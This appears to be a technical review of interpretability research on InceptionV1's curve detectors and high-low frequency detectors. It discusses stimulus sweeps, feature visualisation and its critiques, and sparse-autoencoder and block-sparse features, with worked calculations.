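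Photographs may occasionally produce a response this extreme too. The team measured one curve unit, number 379 in layer 3b (written 3b:379), and found that it was active in 11 per cent of cases, with active values that followed an exponential distribution. If the mean of the active values is μ, the average over all cases, including the zeros, is 0.11μ and the standard deviation is about 0.46μ. A response 24 standard deviations above the average is therefore about 11μ. If the exponential shape continues that far, roughly one case in 570,000 reaches this level. ImageNet contains over a million photographs, and the network applies the unit at many positions in each, so the unit's rarest responses to photographs are probably as strong as its response to a plain drawing of an arc.

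The triangle follows from the range of directions within an arc. At any point on an arc, the tangent is the straight line that touches the arc there and runs in the same direction. Along an arc of length *L* and radius *r*, the tangent turns through

*L* / *r* × 180° / π

An arc 30 pixels long turns through about 29° at a radius of 60 pixels, 57° at a radius of 30, and 115° at a radius of 15. A straight line doesn't turn, and a circle contains every direction.

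Suppose a simplified unit responds whenever some part of the arc runs within 15° of one preferred direction. A straight line excites this unit over 30° of rotation. An arc excites it over 30° plus the angle the arc turns through, which comes to 59° at a radius of 60 pixels and 145° at a radius of 15. Stacked with the largest radius at the top, these ranges form a triangle. The simplified unit reproduces only the outline of the real map. It would respond as strongly to a straight line as to an arc, whereas the real units respond only partially to straight edges, and only within a narrow band of orientations. The real units must therefore combine several directions, each at the right place along the curve.

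The triangles also contain thin streaks where a change in orientation or radius that a person can barely notice moves the response by several standard deviations. The team took this as a sign that the curve units are fragile, and saw the same problem in the edge filters of conv2d1. They reasoned that if changing only two parameters can have this effect, the much larger space of possible pixel changes probably contains worse cases.

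Some of the streaking could come from the drawings. When an arc turns slightly, it crosses a different set of pixels, and anti-aliasing reduces this change but doesn't remove it. One could estimate this effect by drawing every arc at several positions a fraction of a pixel apart and averaging the responses. The overall shape of the triangle is more reliable than any single point in it, whatever causes the streaking.

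The team also varied the shapes' fill and colour, and found the units largely invariant to both. According to Olah and colleagues, the units respond a little more strongly when the two sides of the curve have different colours. This colour difference need not change which orientation a unit prefers.

### Angles as a rival hypothesis

The units tolerate a wide range of radii and even respond somewhat to straight edges, so they might be detecting any shape that has a piece running in the right direction, rather than curvature. The team tested this with angles, which have two straight arms and a corner but no smooth bend.

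The resulting heat map contains two separate bright lines instead of a filled triangle. If φ is the direction in which the whole angle is turned, and δ is the change in the outline's direction at the corner, then one arm runs at φ − δ/2 and the other at φ + δ/2. A unit that responds to direction θ will respond when either arm matches it, which happens at φ = θ + δ/2 and at φ = θ − δ/2. These two responses are δ apart, so the lines on the map approach each other as the angle becomes blunter and δ shrinks.

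The response is strongest where the lines meet and the angle most resembles the unit's preferred curve. This can happen before the angle flattens completely, because the two ends of the preferred curve run in slightly different directions and each arm can match one of them. Fainter responses also appear on the right side of the map, where one arm still lines up with the curve's tangent but the inhibiting arm points outwards from the curve instead of inwards.

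The sceptic is partly right, since one well-placed straight arm is enough to produce some response. But when the team drew a series of shapes that changed step by step from an angle into an arc, the strongest response in the map increased with each step, and the space between the two lines filled in until it formed the triangle again. Rounding a corner replaces a sudden change of direction with a run of intermediate directions, and the units respond more strongly when those directions are present. This is better evidence for curve detection than the arc sweep alone, which includes no other shape for comparison, but it tests only one alternative. The team acknowledged that it couldn't systematically draw every possible shape, and a unit that responds more strongly to arcs than to angles might also respond to spirals or S-bends.

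### Radial tuning curves and the neighbouring layers

Ten heat maps are hard to compare, so the team devised a more compact plot called the radial tuning curve. The direction around a circle gives the orientation of the arc, and the distance from the centre gives the activation in standard deviations. Each unit appears as a petal pointing towards the orientation that activates it most. The plot leaves out the radius of the arcs, but it makes gaps between units easy to see.

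The petals of the ten units are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. Even spacing would put them 36° apart. The family claim is therefore only approximately true of these ten units. Part of the explanation is that layer 3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help cover the gaps. Gorton later found sparse-autoencoder features that fill several of the gaps, which suggests that the network represents the missing orientations in combinations of units.

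Curve units also occur in the layers on either side of 3b. Conv2d2 has two types. One responds to several small nested curves with the same orientation but increasing radii, and the team suspected that this helps later units tolerate many radii. The other responds to a line with shorter lines sticking out from it at right angles. The radial plots of conv2d2 show a main petal and a weaker response 180° away, which the team called an echo. Layer 3a has single-curve units much like those of 3b, except that they have echoes and the 3b units do not.

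Geometry suggests that an echo is a response to the arc's tangent. Rotating an arc by 180° reverses its bend but leaves the tangent at its midpoint in the same direction. A unit that detected only lines in that direction would respond equally to both arcs, while one that detected only the correct bend would ignore the rotated arc. The size of the echo relative to the main petal is therefore a rough measure of how much a unit still behaves like a line detector. The echo's disappearance by 3b fits the idea that the network builds curves from lines over several layers.

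A sweep can lead to the wrong description, as unit 4a:406 in the next layer shows. When the team tested it with drawn arcs, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, except for puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. A circular rim seen this way projects to an ellipse, part of which resembles an arc. The tight bends at the ellipse's two ends might explain the extra responses. The team concluded that the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

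The measurements for 4a:406 were correct. The unit does respond to upward-facing arcs, but an arc is only part of its preferred stimulus. The two extra responses were a warning of this, because a simple curve detector should have only one preferred orientation. Ellipses with varying proportions or rendered cups would be a more informative test.

### Unit 3b:379 on natural images

Since drawn arcs can't establish purity, the team examined how 3b:379 responds to ordinary photographs. Its pre-activation averages about −200, so it is usually far from activating. The team sampled images at every level of the pre-activation. Those with the highest values contain curves like the one in the unit's feature visualisation. Weakly positive values come from curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle. Near zero, the images mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, though some show a curve about 45°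 away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves more than 45° off, so curves in the wrong orientation suppress the unit, an effect visible only in the pre-activations.

Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly contain clocks, which raises the same question as the bicycle wheels discussed earlier. To find out which part of an image excites the unit, the team multiplied the activation of each 3a unit by the weight that connects it to 3b:379. The product is that 3a unit's contribution, or attribution. They then used feature visualisation to combine the contributions for each photograph into one picture, and these pictures showed the curved outlines in the photographs.

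The calculation is slightly inexact because many curve units are in branches that first compress 3a into fewer channels, set negative values there to zero, and only then apply the larger window. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores this intermediate step. The contributions would add up exactly if the pre-activation were a linear function of 3a, as the team described it.

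As a check that doesn't depend on attribution, one member of the team labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He had sampled a fixed number of images from each activation range of width 100. The labels were *curve*, *imperfect curve*, *unrelated* and *opposing curve* (a curve more than 45° from the preferred orientation). Activations differed clearly between the labels, and strong responses came almost entirely from images with curves.

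Strong responses are rare, however. If one simply counts cases, most images with curves produce weak responses or none, and the strong responses hardly show on the graph. The team argued that a case matters more if it contributes more to the unit's average output. They therefore weighted each activation by its size:

contribution of activation *a* = *a* × *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is how often the activation *a* occurs. With an exponential distribution, the 13.5 per cent of active cases that exceed twice the active mean account for 41 per cent of the total activation. For a unit that is active in 11 per cent of cases, these are about 1.5 per cent of all cases. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379.

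The remaining 45 per cent came from images labelled as something else. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the unit to misfire. Some evidence supports the first explanation. After looking at hundreds of similar images, the labeller began to see after-images, which made faint curves hard to judge. The attribution images also revealed subtle curves in many photographs that he had called unrelated.

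But this use of attribution is partly circular. The 3a units with large weights to 3b:379 are mainly line and early-curve units, so an image made from their contributions will probably contain lines and curves whatever the photograph shows. If fur activates some of those line units, the attribution may turn the fur into a faint arc. Using independent labellers, or labelling small patches instead of whole receptive fields, would make the test stronger. The evidence makes it unlikely that the unit's strong responses serve a second function, but it doesn't show how much of its weak activity is related to curves. Olah and colleagues also say their arguments don't exclude rare or weak responses to other stimuli.

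Curve units also seem to have an unexplained preference that the arc sweep didn't reveal. Their feature visualisations contain short lines at right angles to the curve, both inside and outside it, an effect the team named combing. It also occurs in line detectors, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. One possible explanation is that many real curves have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Others are that combing helps the network detect fur, that perpendicular lines increase the contrast with the curve, or that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build the unit. The team didn't clearly favour any of these explanations. A sweep could test whether curve units respond to these lines by adding tick marks to the arcs and varying their length and spacing.

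### Can feature visualisation establish causality?

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation does more than suggest hypotheses: it establishes a causal link, since the optimisation adds only what excites the unit. They also ran the optimisation with an extra term that rewarded different-looking images, still obtained only curves, and took this as further evidence for purity. Later studies have questioned how much feature visualisations reveal about a network's response to photographs.

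In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants used reference images to judge which photographs would strongly activate a unit. They did better than chance when the reference images were feature visualisations, and better still when they were natural images that strongly activated the unit. Experts had no significant advantage over other participants.

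Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each partly covered by a 90-pixel-wide square in an average colour, such as grey-brown. In one version, the square was placed to reduce the unit's activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the version they thought would activate it more. If the references showed what causes the activation, people should be able to tell which square hides it.

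People chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with feature visualisations, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs, and 60 per cent with no references. Always choosing the version that left the main object most visible gave 63 per cent. Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve units, but took their units from the 3 × 3 and pooling branches. The curve units of 3b are concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, so the result doesn't directly concern them. The test also measures what people learn from the images on average, and accuracy varied greatly between units, so curves could easily be among the clearer cases.

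Another objection is that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. A modified unit responded normally to photographs, but for synthetic images it passed on the response of a different unit. A unit for feathers could then produce a visualisation of a doughnut while still responding to feathers in photographs. When they modified the entire last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

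The demonstration shows that a network can process visualisations and photographs by different routes, though no one tampered with the curve units. To see whether this happens in a normal network, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout the unmodified InceptionV1. Each unit in the last layer stands for a known class, so they could measure how closely the activity produced by a unit's visualisation resembled the activity produced by photographs of the same class. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activity produced by an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to that of cat photographs as the activity produced by a photograph of an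 aeroplane would be.

This finding doesn't transfer easily to curve units. A visualisation of a class has to pass through the entire network, where many combinations of textures and parts might produce the same final output. A curve unit in 3b is only a few layers from the pixels, so there are fewer ways to produce the same activation. The same test could settle the matter by comparing the activity in conv2d2 and 3a for optimised curves with that for photographs of curves at the same orientation. The drawn arcs would be worth including too, because a thin line on a white background is no more natural than an optimised image.

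Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing only a function's maximum and minimum, and the images that produce them, isn't enough to reliably predict whether a new image will give a response closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if the function is known to be a neural network. For any function, there is another with the same extremes but sufficiently different values in between. Reliable prediction is impossible even for convex functions, and is possible only in very restricted cases such as a straight-line function of a single input.

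The theorem concerns what feature visualisation alone can guarantee for every possible function. The case for curve detectors also includes responses to drawn arcs and sampled photographs, which provide many of the function's values between its extremes. These responses don't determine the whole function, since the arcs cover only two dimensions of image space, but they are the kind of additional evidence that the theorem shows is needed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other methods. They add that even dataset examples can mislead if someone has manipulated the network.

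Several replies propose improvements to the method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of random noise and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit. A penalty keeps the activity in an earlier layer close to that of the original photograph. In a repeat of the route comparison, these images followed the usual route for their class even more closely than photographs did, while conventional visualisations again performed poorly. In a small experiment with people, accuracy was 58.4 per cent with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with dataset examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The study reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation, but its lead of 2.5 percentage points over dataset examples is half the size of the standard errors, which are about 5 points.

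Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, agree that existing visualisations are often unrecognisable, and guide the optimisation with statistics from real images. This makes the results easier to understand, but it weakens the original causal argument because some of the content then comes from the real images and not from the unit. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes a related conflict, which is that an image may need to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature. It defends feature visualisation as a supplement to other methods and a protection against confirmation bias.

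Sweeping the curvature of a drawing can show that curvature causes the curve units to activate, without relying on feature visualisation. The experimenter changes the curvature, leaves the rest of the drawing as it was, and the response changes. The series from angle to arc is especially useful because it separates roundness from the presence of a correctly oriented edge. These experiments establish the effect only in simple drawings. Extending the conclusion to photographs requires the sampled images and, ideally, an account of the connections that produce the response in both cases.

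### A curve network built by hand

The Circuits team used the network's weights to explain how its curve units detect curves. Oriented edge filters in the first layers feed units that respond to lines, and lines combine into early curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights then connects each early-curve unit in layer 3a to each curve unit in layer 3b. Where the two units prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. A curve unit therefore adds up evidence for small, correctly oriented curves or lines at each point along a larger curve. The same pattern appears in rotated form for the other orientations, so one description covers most of the curve units.

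*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this description by using it to build a curve detector. One of the team set the weights of a new network by hand, without consulting the values in InceptionV1. The network has about 50,000 parameters and uses the same sequence of edges, lines, early curves and full curves. The team then showed the drawn arcs to both networks and compared their heat maps. The hand-set units approximated the responses of the InceptionV1 units across a range of orientations and radii.

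The comparison is a demanding test of the explanation because the hand-built network had to reproduce responses across the whole range of stimuli, not just to the preferred one. It shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce curve tuning, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that mechanism. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Some of these may matter for photographs, since the hand-built detector, unlike the original, isn't robust to changes in colour and texture. Plain drawn arcs don't test this robustness, so two networks with similar heat maps can still respond differently to the same photograph.

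## The same curves tested on sparse-autoencoder features

The ten curve units of layer 3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and some nearby units respond to two different curves. Superposition could explain both findings. In superposition, a network represents features as combinations of units, so it can have more features than units. If so, testing one unit at a time would miss some features and mix others together. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on the network's first five layers and tested their features with the drawn arcs that the Circuits team had used on units.

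### From units to features

At each position in the image, a layer produces one activation per unit. An SAE approximates this list of activations, **x**, as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a fixed pattern across the units, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation, which is never negative, and **b** is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a sparsity penalty:

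λ Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input, and a larger λ makes them sparser. For 3b, λ was 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The SAE took a branch of 96 units as input and had eight times as many features, or 768.

Unlike a unit's tuning curve, a feature's depends on how someone trained the SAE as well as on the network. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained on about 5 billion activation vectors in roughly 500 passes through the data, so about 10 million of the vectors were different, far more than in IRIS. But unlike Mohan and colleagues, Gorton doesn't describe rotating the photographs first, so curves at orientations that are common in upright photographs may have received more features than others.

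Most positions in a photograph, such as those on a plain background, produce only small activations. To save computation, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This adds to the weight that squared error already gives large activations. If the SAE makes the same relative error everywhere, a vector ten times as long adds 100 times as much to the error, and sampling it ten times as often raises that to 1,000 times. The features therefore mainly describe strong responses, such as those to clear, high-contrast outlines. This suits a test with black-and-white arcs, but it makes the features less reliable for studying the faint curves that cause most of a curve unit's activity in photographs.

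The SAE for 3b covered only the 5 × 5 branch. Gorton expected each feature to stay within the branch with the smallest window that could capture it, but an experiment added to the revised paper contradicted this. In an SAE trained on the whole layer, the share of a feature's positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, and many features were spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the restriction probably affected them less than others, but a single-branch SAE still misses any part of a curve feature that lies in another branch. For this reason, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on whole layers, from 4a to 4e. That study used photographs and feature visualisation instead of a stimulus sweep, and found features for animals facing left or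 right.

Gorton also corrected the widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 before using it, so that it matched the network the Circuits team had studied. The copy had a slightly different normalisation step, which changed the network's behaviour enough that it would have made a comparison of old and new tuning curves misleading.

### New petals in the radial plot

Some SAE features had nearly the same heat maps as the known curve units. Others responded most strongly to arcs at orientations where no single unit's response peaked. In Gorton's side-by-side radial plots, the features' plot had petals in several places where the units' plot had gaps.

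The comparison is visual and shows only a subset of the new features, without measuring how well each set covers the circle of orientations. One could measure coverage by taking the strongest response in each set at every orientation and comparing the lowest points of the two resulting curves. A search through 768 features is also more likely than a search through 96 units to find something that responds in a gap. Running the same search on an SAE trained on a random network would show how many gaps get filled by chance.

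The lengths of the petals aren't directly comparable either. Both plots give responses in standard deviations, and a rarely active feature has a small standard deviation. For example, suppose a drawing drives a unit as often active as 3b:379 and a feature active in only 1 per cent of cases to the same multiple of their average active value. If both had exponential distributions, a response of 24 standard deviations for the unit would correspond to 78 for the feature. A longer petal can therefore just mean a sparser feature. The direction of a petal doesn't depend on this scale, so the difference in scale doesn't affect the evidence that features peak inside the gaps.

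A more serious difficulty is that an SAE can produce a petal in a gap by adding two neighbouring units. For example, two units might have bell-shaped tuning curves, each with a standard deviation of 20° and a maximum of 1, with peaks 40° apart. Their sum is 1.21 midway between the peaks and 1.14 at either peak. If the SAE subtracts 1.1 and sets negative results to zero, the new feature responds about three times as strongly midway as at either peak. The feature is properly tuned to the missing orientation, but it adds nothing to what the two units already provided.

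### The double-curve unit

Unit 3b:359 is one of the layer's double curve detectors. (The revised paper uses 359 in both the text and the figure caption, so the 349 in another version's caption appears to be a typo.) The SAE broke this unit down mainly into three features. One responded only to the left-facing curve, another only to the right-facing curve, and the third still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. A higher penalty usually lowers activations, so the rise suggests that the single-curve features took over what the double feature had been contributing.

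But the penalty would have this effect even if the double feature were real. Suppose the activity produced by a left-facing curve has one part specific to that curve and another part shared with right-facing curves. The SAE can represent the parts with two features, for a penalty proportional to the sum of their lengths, or use one feature for the combined pattern, whose length is never greater than that sum. If each part has a length of 1 and they are at right angles, the total length is 2 with two features and 1.41 with one. Raising λ gives this difference more weight, so the double feature shrinks whether or not later layers use it. The experiment shows that an SAE can describe the activity with little use of a double feature, but it doesn't settle whether the network itself treats the two curves separately.

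Maximum activation is also a weak measure, since it depends on a single image. Drawing the two curves separately and then together would be more informative. A double feature that responds to either curve should respond to each one alone, while a feature for a particular two-curve shape should respond much more strongly to the pair. The weights from 3b to 4a matter too. If units in 4a use the left-facing and right-facing features with different signs, the network distinguishes them even though 3b:359 does not.

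Other units split up in a similar way. One unit in 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to divide it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one, both at the same orientation. The Circuits team couldn't classify one unit in conv2d1, which the SAE breaks down into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edge filters. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents these cases as examples, without trying to show systematically that features are easier to interpret than units.

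### What the gaps were

The units must carry some information about the orientations in the gaps, because the SAE calculates every feature from the units' activations and couldn't otherwise have features tuned to those orientations. It is unclear whether the network represents the missing curves as separate features in superposition, or whether the SAE divided a continuous range of orientations into more pieces than the network does.

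Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed how the second could happen. They trained SAEs on points from a plain circle, which has no separate features. SAEs with more features covered the circle with narrower pieces, and the training loss kept falling until there were dozens of pieces. They call this "tiling" the manifold, where a manifold is a continuous family of activity patterns like this circle.

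The sparsity penalty accounts for much of this. When a point lies midway between two feature directions separated by an angle φ, reconstructing it from both requires a total activation of 1/cos(φ/2). This total is 1.41 with four features evenly spaced around a circle, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Adding features therefore keeps lowering the penalty, even though four are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. Michaud and colleagues worried that an SAE might use up its features dividing manifolds this way. In one simulation, where a single common manifold kept taking up features, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things.

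Tiling stopped early when the points also varied in distance from the centre. One likely reason is that each feature has a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature responds within 26° of its direction to points at distance 1, within 63° at distance 2, and not at all at distance 0.5. A feature that makes a narrow tile at one distance is therefore too wide farther out and may not respond closer in. Curves in photographs range from faint to clear, and their activations probably vary in size accordingly, which would limit tiling in InceptionV1. Michaud and colleagues don't claim to know which case real networks resemble.

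The result also depends on how many features can be active at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied this number in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using artificial activations built from known manifolds. With very few active features, the SAE shared features between unrelated manifolds. With about four, small groups of features each covered one manifold well, and with many more, several redundant features responded to every point. The number of curve features in 3b may therefore depend as much on the SAE's settings as on the network.

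Several tests could help distinguish separate features from arbitrary tiles. One is to train the SAE repeatedly from different random starts and repeat the arc sweep each time. Separate features in the network should keep appearing at the same orientations, whereas arbitrary tiles could shift around the circle. Bhalla and colleagues expect this kind of instability when a concept is continuous. Another test is to increase the number of features and see whether the number of petals levels off. The most direct test would be to remove one gap-filling feature from the activations of 3b and measure the effect on 4a. If the only units that change are those that use curves at that orientation, the direction has a specific role in the network. The effect should be compared with that of removing a direction halfway between two existing features, since nearby directions will overlap anyway.

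### Curves as one continuous family

Later work has moved from individual features towards whole families. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, turned each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, and added a mirror image of each. The group crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, received the 3b activity for the original photograph and learned to predict the activity for all 32 versions. Each of its features contains 32 patterns, one for each version, and comparing them reveals the feature's symmetry. A curve feature's patterns matched only after a full turn, while a line feature's also matched after half a turn. The echoes in the arc sweeps had suggested this distinction, and Gorton measured it with photographs.

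The crosscoder's features also formed clearer clusters, such as curves or lines, than those of an ordinary SAE. Part of the difference comes from how similarity was measured. For the crosscoder, Gorton took the highest similarity between two features across all 32 transformations, so two curve features at different orientations could count as nearly identical. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton used plain similarity, which separates such features.

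Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, repeated the arc sweep with a method that groups directions into blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use all its directions freely. One block of 16 directions responded to arcs at every orientation, so its radial plot was a single connected region instead of a petal. The block's output **m** traced a closed loop as an arc of orientation θ turned, and Fel and colleagues split this loop into harmonics:

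**m**(θ) = **m**₀ + Σ (**u**ₖ cos *k*θ + **v**ₖ sin *k*θ)

The first harmonic (*k* = 1) repeats every 360°, the second every 180° and the third every 120°. They accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance.

These harmonics can add up to a petal. Their amplitudes are proportional to the square roots of their variances, so a unit that combined them in these proportions, with their peaks aligned, would fall to half its maximum response about 33° from its preferred orientation. Its response to an arc turned by 180° would be negative, so, like the 3b curve units, it would have no echo. An echo appears if the second harmonic is larger than the first and third combined. Fel and colleagues suggest that curve units whose responses repeat every 180° take input from the second harmonic. This fits their tuning but should be treated cautiously as a causal account, because the echoes occur in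 conv2d2 and 3a, where units can't take input from a block in a later layer.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. The harmonics alone don't establish this. Because enough harmonics can describe any periodic response, they compared their result with a random baseline and found that it was far from random. But ordinary smooth tuning would pass that test too. Ten evenly spaced units with bell-shaped tuning curves and a standard deviation of 20° would have 90 per cent of their variance in the first three harmonics, against 89 per cent for the block, though they would divide it differently among the three, at 43, 30 and 16 per cent. The joint activity of such units also traces a closed loop as an arc turns. Petals and a loop can therefore describe the same activity. The block's advantage is that it keeps the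 family together, so nobody has to find and sort its members. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* treats any such method as a hypothesis about how a network organises its activity, and doubts that blocks will suit every case.

For a block, a sweep should record the direction of the output as well as its size. The size indicates how strongly the family is present, and the direction indicates which member is present. A tuning curve of size alone would make the curve block appear insensitive to orientation, although orientation determines the direction of its output.

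Fel and colleagues also tested a block in DINOv3, a much newer network than InceptionV1. They rendered twelve solid models while moving a simulated sun around and above them. The size of the block's output followed the measured luminance consistently across the objects. The block may simply track how bright a patch is, whatever the cause. Rendering the same objects in darker paint under a fixed sun would separate the effect of illumination from that of surface brightness.

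## Paired textures and high-low frequency detectors

Physiologists had already found neurons that respond to oriented lines and curves, so gratings and arcs were natural choices for a sweep. But the Circuits team also found an unexpected kind of unit in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Plain gratings and arcs don't contain a border between fine and coarse patterns, so the team had to design new stimuli.

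### How the hypothesis arose

Feature visualisations of these units show dense, fine texture on one side and a smoother, coarser pattern on the other. The direction from fine to coarse varies by unit. When the team rewarded variety among the images for unit 3a:136, other details changed, but every image kept the contrast between fine and coarse.

The photographs that most excite 3a:136 share a change in spatial frequency, with or without an object's edge. They often show a sharply focused, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the unit also responds to changes within an object, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues therefore distinguish high-low frequency detectors from boundary detectors.

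But a feather and a blurred background also differ in colour, brightness and contrast, which a drawing can keep the same on both sides.

### Sweeping the border's direction and the frequency ratio

Each image in the sweep has a high-frequency pattern on one side of a border and a low-frequency pattern on the other. The first parameter, the orientation of the whole arrangement, ranges over the full 360° because half a turn swaps the high-frequency and low-frequency sides.

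Sweeping orientation alone would have required the team to pick one pair of frequencies with no good basis for the choice. If the frequencies were too similar, a unit might not respond at all. If they suited one unit and not another, the two units could seem to differ in orientation tuning when they really differed in preferred frequency. The team therefore added the ratio between the two frequencies as a second parameter. Varying the ratio also helps check the orientation results, since a real preference for one direction should appear at many ratios.

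The heat maps show that each unit responds over a limited range of orientations. Together, the units cover the full circle, much as the curve units in the next layer do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this rotational equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has about the same effect as switching to another unit in the family.

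A ratio doesn't specify the two frequencies. Two and eight cycles across the image have the same ratio as four and sixteen, but a unit could easily respond to one pair and not the other. The map therefore shows how much the sides have to differ, but not which frequency works best on each side. Finding those frequencies would take a sweep that varies them independently. The sweep could also include images with one side left blank, to test whether the unit needs a coarse pattern or just an absence of fine detail.

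### Two groups of inputs

A network could build these units in two obvious ways. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain rougher versions that respond to a border between frequencies in one direction, and 3a might only refine them. Or the inputs might respond to high or low frequency regardless of direction, and the direction would come from where in its receptive field the 3a unit takes each kind of input.

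The weights mostly support the second explanation. For unit 3a:110, most of the strong inputs fall into two groups. One group excites the unit from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups are also inputs to the other high-low units, with the positive and negative weights in different positions.

The team summarised this pattern with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simpler ones. Let *W*(*c*, *p*, *u*) be the weight from input unit *c* at position *p* to high-low unit *u*. Then

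*W*(*c*, *p*, *u*) ≈ *h*(*c*) *P*(*p*, *u*) + *l*(*c*) *Q*(*p*, *u*)

Here *h* and *l* are fixed lists of non-negative numbers that give how much each input unit belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. *P* and *Q* give the spatial arrangement of each factor for each high-low unit, and their values can be positive or negative. In practice *Q* is close to −*P*, so each factor excites the unit where the other inhibits it.

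The team set the number of factors to two, so that number isn't a finding. The architecture also makes a simple result more likely. As with many curve units, the inputs pass through a compression step before the larger windows, here 3 × 3, and the team again multiplied the two sets of weights together. The team needed to test whether the two factors represent high and low frequency in general or only particular fine and coarse patterns.

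### Sweeping the factors

The response of the high-frequency factor at a given position is the weighted sum of the input units' activations there:

*H*(*p*) = Σ *h*(*c*) *a*(*c*, *p*)

The low-frequency factor's response, *L*(*p*), is computed in the same way from the weights *l*(*c*). Neither factor should need a border, so the team tested both with images of a single texture and varied its frequency and rotation. If the direction of a high-low unit comes from the arrangement of its inputs, the factors' responses should depend mostly on frequency and little on rotation.

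Averaged over rotation, the high-frequency factor's tuning curve is higher at short wavelengths and the low-frequency factor's is higher at long ones. The wavelengths ranged from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for InceptionV1, the shortest wavelength would be about 22 pixels. The receptive field of a unit in conv2d2 is only 19 pixels wide, so it would never contain a full cycle, and the sweep would mainly compare steep changes in brightness with shallow ones. Smaller images would give finer textures at the same proportions.

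The factors' responses change slightly with rotation. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to the texture, which looks different when rotated because they built it from perpendicular cosine waves. This can only be part of the reason, because a factor that completely ignored orientation would respond equally to any texture and its rotated copy, apart from small effects of the pixel grid and of position. The change must also come from the factor, which sums a limited number of input units that probably have their own orientation preferences.

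The texture may hide some of that preference. Suppose a factor's response to a single grating at angle θ is 1 + cos 2θ, which is 2 at the best angle and 0 at the worst. Its response to a second grating at right angles to the first is then 1 − cos 2θ. If the two responses add, the total is 2 at every angle, and the factor appears to have no orientation preference. Repeating the sweep with single gratings would be a stricter test.

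### From the factors back to the response map

With *Q* equal to −*P*, the pre-activation of a high-low unit is roughly

*z* = Σ *P*(*p*) [*H*(*p*) − *L*(*p*)] + *b*

This formula accounts for the main features of the first sweep. The team noticed that each column of weights follows a 1-2-1 pattern, as in the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector in image processing. For example, a unit's *P* could be 1, 2, 1 down the left column, 0 down the middle, and −1, −2, −1 down the right. If *H* − *L* is *d* on the fine side, −*d* on the coarse side, and 0 on the border, the sum is 8*d* when the fine texture is on the left. Turning the image by 45° reduces the sum to 6*d*, turning it by 90° gives 0, and turning it by 180° gives −8*d*, which the network sets to zero. The unit therefore has one preferred direction in the full circle.

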